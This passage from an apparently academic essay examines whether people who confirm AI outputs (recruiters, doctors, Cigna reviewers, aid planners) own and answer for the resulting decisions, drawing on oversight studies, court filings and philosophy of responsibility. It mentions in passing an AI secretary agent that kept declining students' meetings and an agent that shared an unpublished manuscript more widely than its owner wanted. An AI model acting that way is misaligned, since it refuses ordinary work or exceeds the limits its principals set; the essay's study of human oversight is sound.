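A doctor has to know what the software's standards are to endorse them. Zeiser thinks she needs a general explanation when she starts using the software and a more specific one for each output. A heat map of a medical scan shows her which areas influenced the model's output, but he quotes a warning by Ghassemi and colleagues that what matters is whether it was reasonable to rely on those areas. He therefore prefers, where possible, models that people can interpret from the outset. The therapy predictor that imitates other doctors is especially hard to endorse, because if it doesn't show what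 makes an operation right for this patient, the doctor can only agree with the majority.

A recruiter who understands the software's values but disagrees with them needs to be able to change them. Zeiser compares ways of doing this using a classification by the legal scholar Michal Gal. Some assistants carry out preferences that the user states, some let her choose from a menu, and some predict her preferences from her data. He favours those that let her state or select her values, because the more an assistant relies on prediction, the harder it is for her to see what she would be endorsing. For example, hiring software might learn from her past choices that she favours people from her old university. It would then match her behaviour closely by applying a preference she might be ashamed to see written down.

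If each recruiter chooses her own weights, though, who gets the job can depend on which recruiter reviews the applications. If one sets the weight for experience at 0.7 and a colleague sets it at 0.4, the first will hire A and the second will hire B. The company could reasonably prefer a single weight for everyone, even if that weight is not fully any recruiter's own. In medicine, there is also a good case for matching the software to the patient's values instead of the doctor's. Zeiser allows for such cases, saying that whether a gap is a problem depends on how important individual agency is for the task.

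He also suggests that a decision can be more or less attributable to a person, depending on how well she understands the tool and how closely its values match hers. This seems right, since the recruiter might approve of predicting ratings, have doubts about the 0.7 and not know about the cut-off. But we can't measure how attributable the decision is by counting the choices she has endorsed. If she had carefully approved everything except the weights, and the weights alone put A ahead of B, the preference for A over B would hardly be hers.

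### Readiness to endorse and the act of judging

Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, argues that being in a position to endorse someone else's standards isn't enough to make a decision one's own. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher who founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses, so it carries less authority than Zeiser's article, but it identifies a real weakness in the view that being in such a position is enough.

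Walton describes a recruiter whose software predicts which applicants will be "high performers", using a definition that came with the tool. If someone questioned the definition, she would defend it, listen to objections and perhaps revise it. Walton thinks this readiness is not a judgment, because judging is an act, and she could be ready to defend the definition for years without ever thinking about it. For there to be a judgment, someone must have noticed that defining "high performer" involved a choice about what the firm should value, and must have made that choice. In his example nobody did. If the recruiter says that she has considered the matter and trusts the system, she can answer for her trust, but the definition of merit remains unexamined.

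He calls what is missing authorship, and thinks it requires judgment at five points:

- the ends the system serves
- the standards its outputs must meet
- the checking of those outputs
- the moment when somebody accepts an output and acts on it
- the final form that somebody stands behind

People can settle the ends and standards once, but they have to check, accept and stand behind each output separately. A serious failure at any of these five points can defeat authorship of the whole decision. However, an author doesn't have to do all the work. In Walton's example, a doctor lets software draft her consultation notes, corrects the draft against what happened, and signs it. His own paper is another example. He discloses that AI models helped him draft it, and says that he set the standards, checked every claim and is answerable for the result.

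Walton makes the same complaint about meaningful human control. Its tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and its tracing condition requires somebody to understand the system, but he thinks both take the standards as given. One could object that software built on a corrupt idea of merit already fails the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to the relevant reasons. Walton accepts this, but replies that anyone who makes this criticism is relying on a better idea of merit, and that somebody has to answer for that idea too.

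Walton also argues that standards can be correct without having an author. Software might rank customers' support requests by predicting which are likely to escalate, using a definition of escalation that nobody disputes. The operator understands the software and can change the order, but she works down the list without ever having decided how good a prediction must be before she acts on it, or whether she thinks the order is right. For Walton, the standards are correct, but she is their author only in name. A person can also make a terrible judgment that is his own, as a commander does when he knowingly orders an unlawful attack.

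The commander example is convincing, but the support desk example is less so. People can agree on what escalation is and still disagree about whether to deal first with the requests most likely to escalate. A patient customer who can't pay her staff might wait behind someone who complains about everything. If nobody thought of this, a judgment is indeed missing, but the standard is no longer clearly correct. If somebody did think of it and decided that escalation was a good enough guide to urgency, that person is an author of the standard.

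A clearer example would be an office that came to serve people in order of arrival without anyone deciding that it should. A customer who asked why he had to wait would get a good answer from whoever was at the counter. He would gain nothing by learning that a committee had once voted for the rule. So Walton is right that a correct standard can lack an author, but that may not wrong anyone.

Walton's objection to Zeiser also depends on what endorsement is. Zeiser defines the gap by values that a person hasn't endorsed, which suggests that endorsing is something she does, but he describes the remedy as making her able to endorse them. Suppose the recruiter looks at the 0.7, thinks of a skilled applicant who would lose because of it, and decides that it is still right for this job. She has done more than be ready to defend it. Walton's objection applies to a recruiter who could have done this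 but never did.

A conscious act of judgment can't be necessary to make every decision one's own. Someone who loves languages may put the linguist first without ever having chosen to value languages, and the choice is plainly hers, as we would expect on Smith's account. Requiring such an act is more plausible when the standard comes from someone else, because then something has to happen to make it the person's own.

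### When the author is someone else

Walton doesn't require authors to be the origin of their standards, so a person can be an author in his sense even if nobody chose their first standards, as the Basic Argument maintains. A manager can take her idea of merit from the culture she grew up in and still be its author, provided she has confronted it as a choice and can answer for it. If someone asks her why she holds this idea and not another, she can find that she has no good answer and change her mind. Walton uses the term "adoption" for the act that makes an inherited standard one's own. The manager may use other inherited values when she adopts this one, so the Basic Argument's regress doesn't defeat his account.

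However, Walton also lets people earlier in the process set the ends and standards. Suppose the head of personnel spends a month working out what a job needs and gives experience a weight of 0.7. The recruiter then checks the files, accepts the first name on the list and signs the letter, without having thought about the weight. Walton could say that the decision has authors because somebody exercised judgment at every point, but it doesn't follow that the preference for experience is the recruiter's. His account helps us judge whether the people involved properly thought a decision through, which matters a great deal to the applicants, but Zeiser was asking whether the decision belongs to the person who makes it.

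Walton does leave the recruiter something to judge. He thinks that even if the supplier had thought hard about what "high performer" should mean in general, somebody would still have to decide that the definition was right for this firm and this job. A recruiter looking for a night nurse might notice that the definition rewards people who shine in meetings. She doesn't need to design a better one to see that it doesn't fit.

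It is less clear who counts as having adopted a standard. Walton says that the doctor who signs her notes adopted her profession's standards when she entered it. But a medical student who joins the profession can't have confronted, or even heard of, most of its hundreds of standards. If joining is enough for her to adopt them, then taking a job at a firm that uses the software might seem enough for a recruiter, and buying the software might seem enough for the firm. Walton denies that the firm adopted the software's standard. In his view, it bought a tool that happened to contain a definition of merit.

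Walton can point to a difference in what happens after doctors and recruiters adopt their standards. The medical profession keeps revising its standards and holds its members to them. If a young doctor leaves a patient's allergies out of the notes, a colleague will correct her, and she will learn why allergies belong there. Recruiters won't learn the reasons for their firm's definition of merit in this way if the firm never discusses it. But this suggests that people make standards their own largely by working with them and having to defend them, and that the single act of adopting them matters less than Walton thinks.

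### Verdicts accepted on trust

The recruiter might decide not to think about the weights because she believes whoever chose them knows better. She would then be relying on moral testimony, which means accepting a moral claim because somebody else makes it. The philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always eaten meat and begins to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend with good judgment. The friend tells her it is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

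Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong that would let her explain it in her own words and reach sensible conclusions about similar cases. If someone offered her oysters, she might have to ask her friend again whether eating them is wrong. Hills thinks understanding matters partly because people need it to justify themselves to others. A recruiter who has accepted the weight of 0.7 on trust is in Eleanor's position, but she also has a rejected applicant waiting for an explanation.

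Sarah McGrath asks why deferring to others seems much odder on moral questions than on factual ones. Part of the explanation may be that it is hard to check who is reliable on moral questions. If a stranger tells me the way to the station, I soon find out whether he was right. I would have to use my own moral judgment to check his record on moral questions, and that judgment is what I was unsure about. The recruiter has the same difficulty with whoever decided that the company should reward people with high ratings.

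David Enoch nevertheless defends moral deference. He imagines someone deciding whether to support a war who knows that he has often been wrong about such questions at first, while a friend tends to be right from the start. If he insists on following his own judgment, he is more likely to support an unjust war, and he puts other people at greater risk so that he can think for himself. The example also shows that people can sometimes check an adviser's reliability, because they may later recognise their own moral mistakes and learn whose advice they should have taken.

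Enoch's argument applies quite well to hiring. If the recruiter knows that she overrates charming applicants and that the head of personnel doesn't, she should probably defer to the head of personnel, because the applicants' interest in fair treatment is more important than her interest in expressing herself. This is a reason not to try to close every attributability gap, since she can have a very good reason to let a decision be less her own.

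If the rejected applicant asks why he didn't get the job, she can justify only deferring, just as when she relies on the software's record. But this time she can send him to the head of personnel, who can explain why experience matters so much.

If the weights are an average of what past recruiters did, the recruiter may have nobody to send him to, because nobody judged that the average was right. She would also need evidence that the average was fair, and not only typical, which could come only from somebody's moral judgment.

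The recruiter could instead take moral advice, which Hills distinguishes from trusting someone's moral testimony. A person who takes advice considers the reasons she hears and then makes up her own mind. Suppose the head of personnel tells the recruiter that the new employee will work alone at night, with no one to teach him. If she sees why this makes experience so important, and would now object to giving it less weight, she can explain the decision to the applicant herself. The idea came from someone else, but she understands it and has judged it to be right, so it seems she would gain nothing by having thought of it first.

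### Setting the standards in advance

The recruiter might have a better claim to call the standards her own if she wrote them down before the software started work. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux recommend writing such a document, which they call a "normative agenda", for AI agents such as the secretary that kept declining students' meetings. It sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the matter back to the person in charge.

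A recruiter might use her agenda to tell the software to look for people who can work alone, never to contact an applicant's present employer, to favour a balanced team when candidates are close, and to return any file with foreign qualifications. She would not be the sole author of these instructions, because some of them come with her job. The head of the research group likewise has to protect confidential work because she belongs to an institution, whether or not she writes that down. As Baum and his three co-authors point out, employers, funders and regulators also limit what such people can put in their agendas, so the agendas partly repeat constraints that someone else wrote.

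They suggest that people find out about their own standards by inspecting results. In one example, the research head's agent shares an unpublished manuscript several times, each time for a good reason, such as providing background for a conversation. When she sees that half a dozen people now have a copy, she realises that she wants stricter confidentiality than her institution requires. She hadn't written this down, and may not have known it.

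This makes it harder to believe Walton's claim that people author their ends and standards once, at the start. Suppose the recruiter thinks carefully in January and approves a weight of 0.7 for experience. In June she notices that she has hired nobody under thirty. Her approval was sincere, but she didn't see what she was approving. Whether she now keeps the weight or lowers it, she will have a better claim to the standard as her own than she had in January.

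The normative agenda is a philosophical proposal, and nobody has yet shown that busy people can follow it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* acknowledges that writing agendas and holding inspections could become a ritual that gives only the appearance of control. It also limits its account to a single person in charge, though many personnel departments don't have one. It argues that if effective oversight of high-risk agents requires an agenda and the technology can't yet support one, people should put off using those agents.

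### What the weights leave undecided

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software meant to help aid organisations choose whom to help when there isn't enough money for everyone. The software scores households on seven criteria, and a planner then spends a fixed budget. A person decides how much each criterion counts, can veto the results, and can ask for the reasons behind any of them. Under Nowak's rule, the software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own.

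Nowak has trained the model only on simulated data. He invented a population whose moral preferences he had set, generated about 104 million responses from it, and checked whether the model could recover those preferences. The model passed all sixteen of his checks. The weights in his demonstration of the planner came from this training, not from a person, so the demonstration can't show whether people who choose weights make the resulting decisions their own. But it is useful evidence of how much the weights leave undecided.

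The planner had 12 million dollars for 400,000 invented households and gave a plan to 109,650 of them. Of the 1,000 households with the highest scores, only 384 got one. The other 616 were slightly needier on the whole but more expensive to help, with typical basic needs costing 163 dollars a month instead of 105. Nowak attributes this to the planner's objective, which favors the most improvement per dollar and counts households instead of people. Closing the same share of a family's shortfall therefore counts the same for a family of eight as for a family of two.

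In Nowak's formula, the main part of a household's needs grows with the number of adults raised to the power 0.85, so eight adults need about 3.25 times (4^0.85) as much as two. If both households lack the same share of what they need, and we ignore fixed costs, the larger one costs about 3.25 times as much to help for the same credit, so the planner ranks it far lower. But the money would help four times as many people, so the larger household costs less per person to help.

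Individual results can look strange. One household ranked 281st out of 400,000 and lacked 97 per cent of what it needed, but its needs came to 272 dollars a month, and it got nothing. Another ranked 221,544th and lacked only about 6 per cent, but it got a plan costing 40 dollars because a small payment could close its gap completely.

Changing the weights wouldn't make the planner account for the number of people in a household, because none of the seven criteria measures it. Two of the criteria have the same value for every household, so changing their weights wouldn't change any plan. An aid director could spend weeks choosing the weights, endorse every one of them, and still be horrified to learn that the planner was passing over large families.

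Once she knows, she might ask the developers to count people, or conclude that reaching more households is better and defend that to the families who lose by it. If she does neither, because the weights are all she can change on her screen, she will go on approving queues that depend on a choice she didn't make, and she will no longer be able to say she didn't know about it.

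## How do people behave, and how are they judged, when they confirm automated outputs?

A recruiter who asks where the software is weak, thinks about its weights and looks back over a year of results may be rare. Researchers have studied how much judgment people use when they confirm automated outputs and, separately, how responsible other people consider them. Neither kind of evidence can settle who is actually responsible. Most recruiters might click without reading even though they could have read, and most of the public might be wrong to blame them. But a company that relies on its reviewers to catch mistakes needs to know whether they catch them.

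### Following the software

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other information gives reason to doubt it. A reviewer with this bias may act on bad advice, or may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) recounts the researcher Ben Green's 2022 criticism of policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Green objected that these policies assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that oversight improves the results. He also thought the policies did harm, because an agency could justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that an official was checking it, and then avoid answering for the damage.

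Wilson and his co-authors also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making decisions and rose in tasks that involved creating something. It also fell when the AI was better than the person and rose when it wasn't. This roughly matches the earlier calculation about the recruiter's overrides, since a reviewer who can't tell when more accurate software is wrong does harm by overriding it. However, a person working with AI may do worse than the AI alone but still better than she would by herself.

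A reviewer's override rate is weak evidence of how good her judgment is. If the software is right about 95 of 100 applicants and she overrides it five times, she may have corrected all five of its mistakes or introduced five new ones. Comparing what people choose with and without the software is more informative.

*BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, reports a hiring experiment in which people working without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When a racially biased AI made recommendations, people chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, so their review was a poor safeguard against its bias.

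In Zeiser's terms, the preference for one group doesn't seem attributable to them, because they showed no such preference when they chose alone. Alternatively, some of them may have had a bias they normally kept in check, and felt free to act on it when the recommendation supported it. The two percentages are consistent with both explanations.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured how often people rejected what an AI system offered and how quickly they decided. Their 274 participants each watched ten short flights by a simulated delivery drone. Every flight ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. The AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one, depending on their group.

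People rarely rejected everything. Those with only one available action did so in 22 of 700 decisions, or about 3 per cent, and each of the other groups did so in 6 to 11 of 700. The group figures add up to 50, but the paper's discussion gives a total of 44. People with only one action also decided faster than the rest.

Calling this automation bias would be unfair. On nine of the ten flights the AI left the safe action available, and rejecting everything couldn't have saved the drone. When Faas and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions, the answers showed they were paying attention and could give reasons. But a manager who saw only a 3 per cent rejection rate couldn't tell whether the staff agreed with the software, had stopped thinking or had nothing better to choose.

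Experiments like these are also short, and a recruiter who has already reviewed hundreds of shortlists may behave differently. Wilson and colleagues want researchers to survey people who use AI at work about how often they override it, and to observe how they make decisions. Journalists have obtained internal records of one American insurer.

### Three hundred thousand denials

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, about one of the largest health insurers in the United States. A Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares claims with a list of the diagnoses for which the company accepts certain tests and treatments. Claims that don't match go to one of the company's doctors, who can sign a denial.

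According to the records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that it took ten seconds to do fifty.

Cigna's savings seem to have depended on its doctors being quick, so their speed doesn't look like a lapse of attention. The company sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to turn down about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. If so, Cigna would have lost money by having a doctor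 consider each of these claims properly.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where Cigna and patients suing it set out their positions, the company calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. It says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the patients' complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but a list that turns a diagnosis and a procedure into a proposal to pay or not to pay is an evaluation function.

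Cigna's better argument is that much of the medical judgment had already gone into its coverage policies, which it says rest on peer-reviewed research. If a policy correctly classifies a test as unnecessary for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may need only to check which diagnosis is on the claim, which doesn't take long. The doctor would then be relying on other experts, as a family doctor relies on a radiologist.

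This works badly when the policy doesn't fit the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it wasn't "medically necessary". Van Terheyden appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. He would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer eventually found that the test was justified, and Cigna paid.

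The doctor who handled the appeal seems to have looked at the records but still reached the wrong answer, because the standard they applied made no sense for a first diagnosis. A 1.2-second review is strong evidence that nobody judged the case, but a longer review doesn't show that anyone questioned the standard.

Cigna's doctors would also have learned little from their mistakes, since the company expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), in its account of a lawsuit against Cigna, reports that around 80 per cent of appealed denials were later overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may have been lower. But if 95 per cent of patients never appealed, many mistakes may never have come to light.

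Patients brought the lawsuit in California in 2023, and it is still going on. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of it proceed at the end of March 2025. He dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits under its plans, but allowed three of the patients to argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests. Two of the three can also sue under California's unfair competition law.

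On 30 October 2026, the patients asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Cigna's response is due in January 2027 and the patients' reply in March, under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), so the California court has not yet decided whether the doctors' actions amounted to a proper review. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

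### How observers judge the reviewer

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) asked 300 adults aged 18 to 35, none with legal expertise, how responsible a reviewer was for a bad legal decision. Each participant read one of three versions of a story in which the decision gave too little weight to mitigating facts.

In one version, the AI only found and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation. In another, the AI made a recommendation and gave reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation. In the version with the most AI involvement, the AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

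| Rating | AI organised documents | AI recommended, reviewer could revise | AI did most of the analysis, reviewer confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| Reviewer's ownership of the decision | 5.66 | 4.70 | 3.88 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |

Participants' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell most, by 1.12 points, between the first two versions, although the reviewer could still check everything and reject the recommendation. The ratings fell by only another 0.57 points when the reviewer did little more than confirm, and even then they were close to the middle of the scale. Participants seem to have thought that responsibility comes in degrees, which neither the strict nor the permissive thesis allows for. They also did not treat it as a fixed amount to be divided, since the AI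 gained 2.77 points from the first version to the last and the reviewer lost only 1.69.

People held the reviewer less responsible, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did so because the decision seemed less the reviewer's own. The questions about ownership asked whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgment, and the story had just told participants how much of the judging the reviewer had done, so their answers may have only repeated what they had read. The questions about control had the same problem. Liu and Li acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the three versions of the story changed the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the opportunities to intervene all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

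The responsibility score is also hard to interpret, because it averages answers about legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent errors and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. A participant who thought the reviewer fully responsible for confirming the recommendation but hardly to blame for the outcome would have given a middling score. Liu and Li also began with 318 people and can't say why they left out 18 of them, or whether those 18 had already read a story. They have no record of registering their plans in advance. Still, 18 missing people could not account for a difference of 1.69 points between groups of 100.

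*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two online experiments with 780 participants that varied the reviewer's position but kept the AI's task the same. All participants read about a hospital where an AI system wrongly classified a patient as less urgent, and the patient died. They then rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

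The experiment with 260 participants compared three arrangements. The nurse either had to authorise the system's decisions ("in the loop"), stepped in only when necessary ("on the loop"), or had no control once the system was running ("out of the loop"). Ratings of the nurse were very similar in the first two arrangements but very different in the third, where the average was more than 1.39 standard deviations from either of the others. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed between the out-of-the-loop arrangement and the other two, but by less.

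Participants judged the nurse much the same whether she had approved the classification or only could have stepped in. This fits the permissive thesis quite well, since the power to intervene seems to have mattered more than the act of confirming. If people judge recruiters in the same way, a recruiter won't escape blame by letting the software send job offers while she watches.

The system's responsibility rating was effectively the same in all three arrangements, whereas the AI's rating more than doubled in Liu and Li's study, probably because Liu and Li also changed what the AI did. People may hold a machine more responsible when it does more of the work, but not when its supervisor has less power.

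The experiment with 520 participants used the same three arrangements, and also varied whether the hospital's system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it didn't, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more. The effect was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, once the effect of the nurse's position was set aside. The ratings of the nurse did not differ significantly.

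That should worry anyone who operates such a system. Baum and colleagues think it matters a great deal whether a reviewer can tell when the output is wrong. When the system responds to the wrong things and nobody understands its limits, a nurse is presumably less able to tell. The participants may have missed this, or they may have thought that a person at the bedside should notice a dying patient whatever the screen shows. If they missed it, they were blaming the nurse for being nearby, a familiar risk for front-line staff.

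### How reviewers judge themselves

In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, participants reported how responsible they felt. On the tenth flight every available action led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had done less to cause a crash and had known less about the situation. Having six actions instead of two made no significant difference to how responsible they felt.

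Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But they warn against "pseudo-choices", which look like choices but give people no real influence. Even people with two, four or six actions had no such influence on the tenth flight, because the crash was unavoidable, but they didn't know that. Their ratings may also reflect crashes on earlier flights, but they seem to have felt responsible because they had a choice, whether or not it could have changed the result. A company might therefore make its recruiters feel responsible by showing them three names instead of one, even if it had already decided whom to hire.

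On Fischer's account, people can be responsible for what they do even if they had no real alternative, so the participants weren't necessarily mistaken. Someone who picked a reckless action for a bad reason could deserve criticism for it even if the safe-looking action would also have failed. But it would be odd to blame them for not saving the drone.

The study is less clear about how responsible participants considered the AI. The abstract says that these judgments didn't change with the number of actions, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one action and six. Participants who had a choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. Faas and colleagues find this troubling because most philosophers deny that such systems can be morally responsible, and an overseer who thinks otherwise may assume that the AI has already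 considered the moral side of a decision.

Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee that people will be careful, either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on self-driving cars. People who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of the situation to take back control. Participants generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. Although these findings concern intentions rather than observed driving, they suggest that a recruiter could sincerely accept responsibility for every hire without opening the files.

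### A real loss or an excuse?

When a reviewer says that a decision didn't feel like hers, she may be describing it accurately or making an excuse. Asking her about successes as well as failures would help distinguish the two. If the software made the judgment, she should feel as little ownership of a good hire as of a bad one. If she takes credit for the good hire but blames the software for the bad one, she is making an excuse. The experiments on the legal decision, the hospital and the drone can't provide this test, because they measured responsibility only for bad outcomes.

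In the drone study, participants with only one action really had less control than the others, since they could only take it or let the drone fail. They were probably right to feel that they had done less to cause a crash. Their feeling that they knew less is harder to explain, because they had received the same training and could see all six actions, including the greyed-out ones. Perhaps they paid less attention because they had so little to decide, which would also explain why they decided faster. Or perhaps they had concluded that a crash wasn't their fault, and then played down what they had known.

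A reviewer can also be right that she didn't make the judgment and still have no excuse. If a Cigna doctor approved fifty denials in ten seconds, he can truthfully say that he didn't judge whether those patients needed their tests, but that is what the patients are complaining about. It was his job to make that judgment, and whether he has an excuse depends on why he didn't. Much of the blame belongs to the company if it gave him more claims than he could have read, but he is responsible for giving up the judgment if he had time to read them and preferred to clear the batch.

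The same is true of the recruiter. Someone with only one available action and seven seconds to take it can do little to make the decision their own, but the recruiter can usually open the fourth applicant's file. If she never does, she may be right to feel that the software chose, but the fourth applicant would still have good reason to be angry with her.

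## Can a person become responsible by declaring that they are?

Suppose the recruiter writes to the fourth applicant, "I take full responsibility for this decision." If she could have opened his file and never bothered, she was responsible for that before she wrote anything, and the letter only admits it. But suppose she had taken every reasonable care. She had checked the software's record, compared its rankings with her own reading of the files for two years and found nothing wrong. The person she hired still turns out badly, and the supplier then discovers a hidden fault that had pushed the fourth applicant down the list, although he was clearly the best. She wasn't at fault, and the judgment that he came fourth was never hers. If she is responsible for it after writing the letter, the letter may have made her so. (This isn't the gradual process that Fischer and Ravizza call "taking responsibility".)

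### Owning what someone else did

Thomas Hobbes thought that people could own actions they hadn't performed. In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651), he distinguishes the actor, who speaks or acts on someone's behalf, from the author, who owns what the actor says or does. If a merchant sends a servant to bargain for a horse, the merchant is the author of the agreement and has to pay as if he had made it himself. Someone can therefore be an author in Hobbes's sense without having made the judgment, as when the merchant knows nothing about horses and relies on the servant to choose one.

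The master does need to have given the servant authority, and he owns the servant's agreements only as far as that authority goes. If he set a limit of ten pounds and the servant agreed to fifteen, the seller can't hold the master to the agreement, and should have asked about the limit. But people can also give a representative authority "without stint", and then they own everything he does in their name.

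A person can authorise an act without knowing its details, provided she knows roughly what power she is handing over. A woman who signs a power of attorney doesn't have to know which contracts her lawyer will make, but if she thought she was signing for a parcel, she hasn't authorised any of them. By this standard, the recruiter knows enough to authorise a ranking of applicants by their suitability for the job. If a fault made the software rank them by the length of their file names, she could say that she never authorised that. It would be harder for her to say the same about a weight of 0.7 for experience, because she wanted a ranking, any ranking requires weighing one strength against another, and she left the weighing to the supplier.

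The recruiter is herself an actor, because she hires people in the company's name and the contracts bind the company. Hobbes adds that if an author orders an actor to break the law of nature (rules of conduct that people can discover by reason), and the actor has already promised to obey, only the author breaks it. A recruiter whose employer told her to confirm unfair rankings would then have a complete excuse. Few people would accept this now, since we don't excuse a soldier for shooting prisoners just because an officer told him to.

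Hobbes's account is more convincing about who has to bear the consequences of an act. But bearing the consequences of a judgment doesn't make it yours. If the servant lied to the seller to get a better price, the merchant might have to repay the difference, but we wouldn't call him a liar if he knew nothing about the lie. The recruiter could own the ranking in the same limited way. She would have to deal with its results, but the preference for experience still wouldn't be hers.

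### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a person can accept blame and punishment ahead of time for things she will neither do nor control. They discuss a future military robot that sets its own goals and might, for instance, attack surrendering soldiers. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not use such robots, because nobody could fairly take the blame for what they did. He reasoned that the commanders wouldn't have controlled the robots, and that punishing a robot is pointless if it can't suffer.

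Champagne and Tonkens think Sparrow overlooked a possibility, though they don't endorse these weapons. A president or general could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting the blame for whatever the robots do as a condition of holding the post. She would have to sign willingly, knowing that the robots make their own decisions. If somebody forced her, signing wouldn't make her responsible, and whoever forced her probably would be instead. If no one is willing to sign, the army shouldn't use the robots. Champagne and Tonkens say we don't have to accept the objection that she must have some causal link to an act before we can blame her for it, because people can create the link by agreement.

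Kiener objects that the agreement would achieve nothing, because blame implies fault. If the commander was at fault, perhaps because she sent out untested robots, she deserves blame whether or not she signed. If she wasn't at fault, her signature can't make blame fitting, just as people can't make hatred of them fitting by announcing that they deserve it. He argues that this holds on all the main theories of blame, whether they treat it as a judgment, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in one's relationship with the person.

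A defender could point out that the law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault. Kiener replies that most such offences are minor and carry little stigma, and that the burden normally falls on those who gain most from the risk, none of which fits a commander facing punishment for a massacre. Her agreement to accept liability is weak support for punishing her, because she would have given it once, before she could foresee what the robots would do. Letting her decide within the job whether to accept liability would be fairer to her, but she might refuse, and then again nobody could be held responsible.

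I think Kiener is right about blame, and praise gives us another reason to agree with him. Champagne and Tonkens want the commander to receive credit for the robots' good deeds too, though they admit that this is less intuitive. If a robot autonomously rescued a child while the commander was asleep, it would be absurd to call her brave because of a form she had signed earlier. It seems just as odd to call her cruel because of that form if the robot killed the child.

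They also expect that a commander who faces punishment will work hard to make sure the robots behave. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that she would deserve the punishment. Threatening to punish her brother would make her careful too, even though he wouldn't deserve it.

Their proposal works better for burdens that don't imply fault. One of their examples is a ship's captain who takes the blame for her officers' conduct because it is part of her job. If she had no part in it, the owners might still replace her to restore confidence, but other sailors could go on thinking she was an excellent captain who had bad luck. Hobbes uses the word "surety" for someone who undertakes to perform if another person fails to. A man who guarantees his friend's loan has to pay if the friend doesn't, but nobody accuses him of borrowing recklessly. The head of personnel could likewise agree in advance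 that her department will pay for a fresh review whenever the software turns out to have been faulty.

### A power like promising

Kiener thinks a declaration can create responsibility if it is a declaration of answerability. He argued in 2022 that people can make themselves answerable for harm done by AI just by communicating that they hereby do so, even after the harm has happened. He calls this a normative power, and returns to the idea in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025). People use normative powers all the time. A patient who consents to surgery makes it permissible for the surgeon to cut her open, and someone who says "I promise to drive you to the airport" gives himself a new duty.

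Kiener uses "answerability" to mean an obligation to give those entitled to ask an explanation of what happened. It can bring further obligations, such as apologising, finding out how the victims are and taking precautions against a repetition. Being answerable doesn't make anyone blameworthy, so his own objection to the blank cheque doesn't apply.

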